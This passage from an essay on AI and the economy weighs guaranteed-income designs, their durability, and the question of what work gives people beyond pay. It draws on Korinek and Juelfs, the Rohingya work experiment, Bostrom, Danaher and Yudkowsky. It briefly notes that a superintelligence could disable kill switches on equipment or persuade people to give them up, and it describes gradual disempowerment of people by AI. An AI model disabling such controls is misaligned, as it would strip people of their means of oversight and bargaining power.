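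The calculation also assumes that the government would do nothing for 18 months without a guarantee. If Congress started payments within three months, as fast as it moved in 2020, an early guarantee would add only those three months of help. B would fall to about $18,000, no more than C, and the early guarantee would not be worth enacting. But Congress can move that fast only if it recognises the emergency and can still raise the money.

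### Could anyone keep the promise?

Broderick proposed a guaranteed income in 1998 as "an inviolable constitutional entitlement". Hanson (1998) answered that no constitutional entitlement is inviolable. A transition violent enough to take away most people's work might also disrupt the government that was supposed to pay them and the public goodwill that the scheme relied on. Hanson suggested that people buy private insurance now against losing out, and that governments stop obstructing it.

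Alaska's experience supports the first part of this. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Still, Alaskans have received something every year, which is a better record than Hanson's remark would suggest.

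Governments have also begun to think about the more severe case. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants had to manage an economic crisis caused by advanced AI, while social legitimacy, economic stability and control of the technology were all at risk of collapse. Such games can't measure how likely a collapse is, but they are a sensible way to find out what a government would need to have ready.

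Private insurers would probably do worse. An ordinary insurer can promise to rebuild any of a million houses because only a few burn down each year. If AI took away most people's wages, nearly every customer would claim at once. Suppose a million people each buy a policy that pays $60,000 if this happens, and the chance is 10 percent. A fair premium is $6,000, so the insurer collects $6 billion but would owe $60 billion if the event occurred. It could pay only if it had invested the premiums in something that rose tenfold in that event, such as shares in AI companies. Customers could do as well by buying the shares themselves, but the people who most need protection can't afford the shares or the policy.

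An insurer also needs courts to enforce its contracts and a currency that keeps its value. Germany's hyperinflation in 1923 made private life-insurance policies almost worthless. It also destroyed the public pension scheme's reserves, but the scheme survived because a government can pay pensioners out of current revenue. Hanson's objection is a good reason to lower s, but not to think that a private promise would have a higher s.

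Hanson also asked where the money would come from, and warned of huge taxes on the goods that automation had made cheap. One answer is to tax what economists call rents, which are returns above what is needed to persuade someone to invest. A tax on ordinary profits discourages people from building machines, but Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on rents does not. Land is the clearest case, since landowners can't respond by making less of it or moving it abroad. If AIs bid up the price of land, as Barnett expects, revenue from taxing it would grow just as revenue from taxing wages disappeared.

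### Do governments provide for people because they need them?

A government might survive the transition and still stop paying the guaranteed income. *Forging a new AGI social contract* describes the modern bargain between citizens and states as an exchange in which citizens contribute work and taxes and receive protection and economic security. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, citizens have nothing left to offer in return.

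L Rudolf L, who had raised this worry in 2024, developed it with Luke Drago in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Rulers who rely on oil revenue don't need an educated, healthy population to tax, and many have neglected theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader case. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, voters, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests without anyone staging a coup, and problems in one could worsen the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers might lobby for laws that weaken voters' influence.

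Trammell and Ho note that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers in cities, and these workers could organise strikes. If that is why the poor gained political power, they could lose it when their strikes no longer matter.

But Trammell and Ho suspect the argument is too fatalistic. Every developed country already pays large sums to people whose work it doesn't need, especially the old. They also point out that a society can keep up a habit of sharing if people punish anyone who breaks it. For example, when one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect pay for the courts that pursue the cheat.

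Pensions are a weaker precedent for a guaranteed income than they seem, because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them selfish reasons to support pensions. The owner of a robot company has less reason to expect to end up with no property. Still, pensioners show that people who can't threaten to strike can protect their incomes by voting. The argument that a guarantee would fail once people lost their bargaining power therefore also has to show that elections would stop mattering when human work did.

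Oil states are a fair test of that step, and their outcomes differ. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its people have shared in the money. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when it found oil in the 1990s, and many of its people are still poor. Kuwait and Qatar don't fully fit either side's argument. Neither is a democracy, but both give citizens generous benefits and give far less to the migrants who do most of the work. Their rulers evidently don't base benefits on whose labour they need, but they do decide who counts as a citizen.

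If it matters so much which institutions exist before the money arrives, that is a reason to enact a guarantee early, while people can still vote and strike for it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* similarly argues that redistribution cannot work if AI companies volunteer it, because the powerful rarely hand down social contracts and the people affected usually have to extract them. In June, Trump said he would meet the heads of AI companies to discuss "giving back" to the public, according to Fortune (2026). The talks may produce an offer, but companies could easily withdraw it once they no longer need public approval.

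How much this worry lowers s depends on how long people need the money. Suppose that once work has lost its value, there is a 5 percent chance each year that a government abolishes the guarantee. The guarantee then has a 90 percent chance of lasting two years, but only about an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. So the loss of bargaining power matters little if people need the payments only for a short transition, and much more if they would have to live on them for the rest of their lives.

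### Cash, capital or a piece of space

Some designs are meant to last longer by giving people something other than a promise of cash. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the machines that produce the income. The first four rows below follow their scheme, and the last two come from elsewhere.

| Design | What each person gets | How they could lose it |
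|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from taxes | A legislature cuts it |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends on shares that the state owns | A legislature spends the money on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They sell too early, or the law stops protecting small shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own that they can shut down | Somebody disables the switches |
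| Universal basic compute | A share of computing power | The owner of the data centre cuts them off |
| Rights in space | A tradeable claim on unused resources | Somebody else gets there first and ignores the claim |

If an AI company moves abroad, a public wealth fund that owns its shares still receives dividends, while the government may no longer be able to tax it. The most ambitious current plan for such a fund is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a Chinese survey of such plans, reports that the bill would require large AI companies to put half their shares into a national fund, which would pay Americans 5 percent of its value each year. If those companies were worth a hypothetical $5 trillion, each of 340 million Americans would get about $370 a year. The companies would have to be worth about 33 times as much for the payment to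 reach $12,000.

A wealth fund pays most if the owners of AI become very rich, which is when people without property are most likely to need the money, and nobody has to pass a new tax at that point. But it pays little at the start of a transition, before the growth arrives. Its value to the public also depends on who owns it. In October, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to its shareholders' approval. The company would own that fund, so the public would have no right to the money.

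If people own shares themselves, their income no longer depends on the legislature, but they can sell the shares. Russia tried something close to this in 1992, when it gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of Russian industry. Trammell and Ho note that a government could restrict such sales, just as it could stop people from borrowing against a basic income. They also ask why the government shouldn't pay cash instead and let people buy shares if they want. Their possible answers are that many people would save too little, that big funds get better investments than small savers, and that widespread ownership protects everyone from domination by a few. The trial's recipients saved little, which lends some support to the first answer.

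The kill switches would let people halt production, as strikers do. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that a mechanism for destroying vital equipment would be very risky, but they include it to show how far control could go. The switches might help against a human owner who wanted to stop sharing. They would be much less useful against a superintelligence, which could probably disable them or persuade people to give them up.

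Altman's preferences have moved along this scale. By May 2026 he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). A share of computing power would guarantee people the use of AI, but they would have to sell it to pay rent. The price of a fixed amount of computing is also likely to keep falling, so the share would have to be a fraction of the total. It would then resemble a share in the industry, except that the holder would depend on a data centre to supply the computing every day.

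Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, suggest giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, in a single distribution spread over time. They think this may be the least disruptive approach, since it takes nobody's existing property. It would resemble Yudkowsky's equal shares of the Solar System, but without a Sysop to enforce them. The lack of an enforcer is the main difficulty, because nobody will pay much for a claim on an asteroid unless they expect the first company to get there to respect it. People would also be tempted to sell their rights cheaply during the transition, when they needed food, and would then miss the growth that made the rights valuable.

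### A guarantee that waits

Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined several long-term scenarios for AI and the American economy and concluded that policies that work across scenarios would be especially valuable. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* looked for such policies by using an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 policies on work, welfare and tax, in conditions ranging from mild disruption to a world without paid work. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre and industrial policy in support, and calls this a "least regret" strategy.

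Regret here usually means how much worse a policy does in some future than the best policy for that future. Suppose that doing nothing is best if AI fizzles but leaves the country 100 units worse off if wages disappear, while a negative income tax wastes 5 units in the first case and is best in the second. The largest possible regret is 100 for doing nothing and 5 for the tax, so choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret favors the tax. This method avoids having to guess q, which helps when people's guesses differ so much, but it can let a very unlikely future determine the choice. The scores also came from AI agents, so they are closer to informed opinions than to evidence.

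A shorter essay with the same title, by Jacobs and Imas (2026), compares 11 policies and adds a test that bears directly on s. Besides welfare, feasibility and durability across scenarios, it asks how far each policy gives people agency and democratic power. (The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says that its pieces are not Google's official view.)

A negative income tax suits an uncertain future because it needs no new law when wages fall. A universal basic income has the same advantage, but its larger budget may make it harder to pass. But if the government makes negative income tax payments after people file a yearly tax return, a household with three months' savings could run out of money long before the payment came. To prevent this, the government would have to pay monthly and respond to lost wages within weeks.

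Another way to reduce C is to pass the law now but start paying only when people need it. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes a tax on company shares that takes effect when an index of job disruption rises. The index draws on published figures for underemployment and on whether wages are keeping up with prices. Until the index rose, people would have no reason to work less, so the insurance would cost almost nothing. But this index would miss someone who wanted to be a programmer but works full time in a café.

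Amodei and Anthropic also want to wait for evidence, but without an automatic trigger. In June he called for better data on job losses, wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he thinks much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. This might include a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would likewise begin by expanding unemployment insurance. It reserves basic income, wealth funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment, and says Anthropic is less certain what to do in that case.

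Waiting to enact a guarantee makes sense in a slow takeoff, because the country avoids paying for one it may never need. In an 18-month takeoff, Congress might still be debating the taxes to fund it when most households ran out of savings. Amodei expects fast growth to "create the tax base for shared prosperity", as Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*. Growth probably would create that tax base, but wages could disappear before it did.

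Waiting to start payments also makes a guarantee easier to repeal. Millions of Americans receive Social Security, and politicians who propose to cut it can expect to lose votes at the next election. A guarantee that has never paid anyone has no recipients to defend it, so a legislature could quietly end it in the years before the takeoff. A dormant guarantee is far cheaper than one that pays from the start, but it is less likely to still exist when people need it.

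## Would people still have something to do?

People get more from a job than money, but guaranteeing that nobody goes without replaces only the money. On 23 July 2001, in reply to Yudkowsky's three cases, Samantha Atkins asked what would lead people "to understand work in a world of abundance they are not accustomed to". She doubted that sharing out the Solar System would be enough. People who had always earned a living would have to find another way to spend their days.

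Broderick wrote in 1998 that people fear unemployment because they would lose both an adequate income and meaningful activity. A guaranteed income deals with the first fear. He took the second just as seriously, and warned that a generation of young people with nothing worthwhile to do would wreck other people's cars and murder each other.

Broderick's hope came from Robert Theobald, who had argued for a guaranteed income in the 1960s. Theobald expected people who no longer needed wages to form "consentives", groups that would make things together because they wanted to. Broderick saw something like this in garage bands, high-tech start-ups and internet interest groups, though he admitted that well-paid parents usually funded them. He also thought that molecular factories would eventually make even these hopes out of date. That is true of groups that make things because people need them,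 such as chairs, but less true of garage bands, whose members mostly want to play.

### Who should stop working first?

Economists usually treat work as a cost, because it uses up time that people could enjoy. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, start from this view and ask who should work as machines improve. In their model, a person's well-being is

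u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

Here c is what the person consumes, c₀ is the minimum they need to survive, and ℓ is the fraction of their time they spend working. Both u and v rise with more goods or more leisure, but each addition is worth less than the one before. The person can consume wℓ + T, where w is what they would produce by working all the time and T is income from other sources, such as property or a guaranteed income.

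If w + T is below c₀, the person dies. If T alone is enough to live on, they should work only if w is higher than

v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

which is the value of the first bit of leisure they would give up, divided by the value of an extra dollar. Richer people gain less from an extra dollar, so they need a higher wage to make work worthwhile. If u and v are both logarithms, the threshold is simply T − c₀. Suppose that survival costs $10,000 a year. Someone with $50,000 from other sources should then work only if working all the time would bring in more than $40,000. Someone with $1 million should work only if it would bring in more than $990,000.

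Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who divides work and goods to maximise total well-being. The planner gives everyone the same amount of goods but assigns the most work to the most productive people. As machines produce more, the least productive people stop working first, because they enjoy leisure as much as anyone and society loses little without their work, and eventually everyone stops. Welfare programmes do the opposite when they require people on low wages to work for their benefits.

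The planner is imaginary, and Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that the model leaves out incentives. A surgeon who worked long hours for the same income as people who did nothing would be tempted to stop. But the model shows that if machines produce enough, a country gains little by making people work just so they can eat.

Jobs can also provide friends, a daily routine and a sense of purpose. When Korinek and Juelfs include these benefits in their analysis, people who dislike their jobs should stop earlier, and people who enjoy them enough should continue even if they produce nothing useful. For some, no amount of goods could make up for losing their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs think such people are a minority, citing a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide were not engaged at work. They infer that most of these employees would give up their jobs for less than their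 wages. This inference is shaky because someone can be bored at work and still miss the job badly once it is gone.

In this model, people who value work will choose it, so the government has no reason to push them unless their choices are mistaken or affect others. It should then pay a subsidy of

(benefit to others + real benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects) / value of an extra dollar

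for each additional unit of work, where the benefits are those other than pay and output. If work keeps a country politically stable, that raises the subsidy. If commuters hold each other up in traffic, that lowers it, and the subsidy could even become a tax. The same goes for a man who believes that work makes him happy but would be happier at home with his family. The formula also implies that if these benefits stay the same, the subsidy should grow as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them.

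Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people would agree on how large the benefits of work are, and they favour a basic income with no work requirement. They note that people who lose their jobs tend to become less healthy and more isolated, and their children do worse at school, while people who retire become happier on average. Unlike the unemployed, retirees have customs to follow and can tell themselves they have earned their rest. Korinek and Juelfs hope that humanity could retire in this way. They add that it might take a new generation to embrace such a life, but a hard takeoff would not leave time for one to grow up.

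### Work and cash in a refugee camp

What people get from work besides pay is hard to measure, because the unemployed are also poorer, and some were unhappy or ill before they lost their jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separated the effects of work from those of pay. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled mass killings in Myanmar. Bangladesh does not allow the refugees to take formal jobs, and many have little to do all day.

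The researchers chose five people in each of 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned the blocks to three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a short weekly survey. People in the work group also walked around their block four times a day, on about three days a week, and recorded on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. This took around two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid groups would use the information to improve services.

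| Group | Blocks | What they did | Weekly pay | Change in well-being, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | Survey | $0.60 | – |
| Cash | 33 | Survey | $5.30 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Work | 83 | Survey and about three days' work | $5.30 | +0.21 |

The last column is an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, stability and a sense of control over one's life. The cash was enough, by the researchers' estimate, to double what a refugee could consume in a week. It made people more satisfied with their lives but did little for the rest of the index. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that a year of weekly counselling achieved among Rohingya mothers in the camps. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

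At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70 percent were willing to work it for nothing, and 55 percent preferred unpaid work to answering a short survey for about $2.50, which was roughly what the average refugee had in savings. In the abstract of the published version, the figure for those who would give up cash to keep working is 66 percent.

Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason for the benefit. Meeting people did not seem to explain it, and giving workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. The clearest change was in how people ranked themselves within the family. Men who worked ranked themselves higher, while men who received only cash ranked themselves slightly lower. Women ranked themselves higher in both groups.

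This could mean that the benefits would disappear in a world where nobody worked. A man in the camp who feels ashamed because husbands are supposed to earn is comparing himself with men who do, and after a takeoff that ended all paid work, there would be no such men. But most of the refugees had already been in the camps for about two years, surrounded by other people without jobs, and the expectation that husbands should earn had not gone away, though it might just need much longer to fade.

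The refugees also had fewer ways to use their free time than rich people would have after a takeoff. They were poor, could not travel freely, and in many cases were grieving. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other places and kinds of work. The study is good evidence that cash does not automatically replace what people get from a job, but weak evidence that nothing else could. It also suggests that a role can benefit people without being a career, since the refugees benefited from counting their neighbours for about seven and a half hours a week.

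### When nobody needs your effort

That job could be useful only if aid groups needed somebody to do the counting. Superintelligence could remove the need for human work almost everywhere. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what they would then live for. He calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires anyone's effort. Scott Alexander explains in his review of the book that most earlier utopias were "shallow" by comparison. People in them still fell ill and had to share scarce goods, but their societies handled these problems better.

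According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom makes a similar distinction about work. If machines take only people's jobs, he thinks the solution is a culture of leisure, with schools that prepare children for friendship, art, sport and conversation instead of employment. The harder case is when effort is pointless outside work too. You would not need to exercise if tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, or study Italian if an AI could edit your brain so that you spoke it.

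A slow takeoff might give people years to get used to life without jobs before they had to ask why anyone should learn anything. In a hard takeoff, they could lose their jobs and face that question almost at once.

Bostrom is fairly optimistic. People could have intense pleasures and experiences of great beauty, and an AI could set them challenges that stretched their abilities. He also suggests honouring the traditions of one's elders, and what Arena Magazine calls a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you personally to do something. For example, your sister might want you to give a speech at her wedding because you are her sibling, even if a machine could write a better one.

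Some philosophers hold that a meaningful life has to add something good to the world. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning. Without that, it is hard to say whether people in Bostrom's utopia would be better off overall.

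The philosopher John Danaher is more enthusiastic. Danaher (2019) argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that even people who like their jobs are part of a bad system. Employers have too much power over workers, jobs are increasingly insecure, and people organise their whole lives around staying employable. Each person has good reason to take a job, but the result is bad for most of them. He therefore welcomes automation, as long as a basic income or something similar keeps people from destitution.

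But Danaher argues that machines good enough to end work would also take over science and much of charity, which people might have hoped to have more time for. He thinks people should leave these to the machines and spend their lives on friends, family and games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to hit it there with a club. Danaher adds that a game must serve no higher purpose, although the skill and friendship people gain from it are real.

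Danaher's best argument is about craft. A furniture-maker who loves the work often has to cut corners to make a living. If nobody bought furniture from people, the furniture-maker could take as long as a good chair required. Chess supports this, because computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and people still devote their lives to the game. But they play against other people, and some play for money or fame. Danaher admits that the desire for status would survive the end of work, but he thinks removing the need to earn would still be an improvement.

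Danaher also argues that idleness can be a good way to live, because idle people are freer from other people's demands. He cites basic-income experiments in which recipients put their time to good use, but recipients in the later OpenResearch trial mostly used it for leisure. This doesn't weaken his argument much, since he doesn't think leisure needs to be justified.

### Being needed

By the end of 2008, Yudkowsky had come to share much of Atkins's worry. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the Culture, a society in Iain Banks's novels. Its people are healthy, live for about four centuries and can have almost anything they ask for, because superintelligent "Minds" run everything. The people justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that "the humans need to be needed", but the Minds have no use for them and could do this work better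 and faster alone.

He compares this to the children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who fight a witch alongside a magical lion who could have beaten her without them. Giving people small parts that any Mind could play better would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky would keep superintelligences out of people's way, or create future people who didn't mind being unnecessary. He also hopes existing people could gradually become more intelligent. One reader replied that somebody would want to become superintelligent all at once, and everyone else would then have a new superintelligence in their way.

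*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example of help that makes effort meaningless. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. If it had predicted that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to how much you ended up with. If the AI instead gave you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earned, it would help you far more, but every dollar you earned would add to your total.

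Forms of guaranteed income differ in the same way. A top-up withdrawn dollar for dollar works like the first AI, while a universal basic income or a negative income tax works more like the second. This is a reason to prefer the latter two policies, as long as people can still earn something.

Yudkowsky's own solution is a world with better rules, which are the same for everyone and simple enough to understand. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying to gravity to spare them. An AI could make the world safer with rules of this kind and then leave people to plan their own lives. This is a considerable change from the Sysop of 2001, which would do nearly anything people asked, though the Sysop's equal shares and fixed property rights would fit the new plan well.

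In *31 Laws of Fun*, also from January 2009, Yudkowsky recommends getting rid of drudgery to make room for better challenges, "rather than eliminating work". He also thinks that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, which is a problem for Danaher's utopia. A reader answered that people could carry friendships and lessons from one game to the next. That is a fair reply about friendships, but the games would still have no consequences outside themselves.

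Another of Yudkowsky's suggestions, smaller communities, may be more practical. People evolved in bands of about 50, where many could be the best at something, but now compare themselves with billions. In smaller communities, more people would have a role that others noticed. The refugees' concern with their standing in the family, a still smaller group, fits this idea.

### Does this count against a guaranteed income?

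A hard takeoff could make everybody rich and still leave people without a role. This is a serious objection to the takeoff, but it doesn't show that anyone would need a guaranteed income, because a monthly payment doesn't provide a role either. The refugees who received only cash gained little besides the money. Equally, someone who opposes a basic income because it robs people of purpose should oppose a Sysop that gives them everything free, because people aren't needed under either arrangement.

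A government could require people to work for the payment. Korinek and Juelfs mention a rule that would make companies hire a certain number of people for each million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. If companies had to hire more people than they wanted, they would have a reason to offer enjoyable jobs. But many of these would be the kind of pretend jobs that Yudkowsky dismisses. He may be too quick to dismiss them, since the researchers invented the counting job for their experiment and it still did people good. However, the refugees believed their work was useful, and it might have done less for them if they had known that a camera could do it better.

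Money could also create some roles indirectly. Korinek and Juelfs describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which people might want a human to do even when a machine does them better. These jobs would last only if customers could tell humans from machines, still preferred humans, and had enough income to pay them. A guaranteed income would help with the last condition. A recipient could hire a human singing teacher, who could spend the fee on another person's pottery. An AI that handed out finished goods would give people less reason to trade with one another, though it could solve this by giving them something to exchange.

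The AI's designers would have to make it hold back to leave people with tasks that matter. If it let people govern their own towns or bring up their own children without stepping in at every mistake, they would have real responsibilities, and perhaps some of the bargaining power that workers have now. But some of their mistakes would hurt other people. Danaher argues that if driverless cars were safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving. The same reasoning would rule out human surgeons and perhaps human mayors. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did. An AI that followed both views would take over wherever a failure could kill a bystander, and leave people projects that mainly risked their own time and pride.
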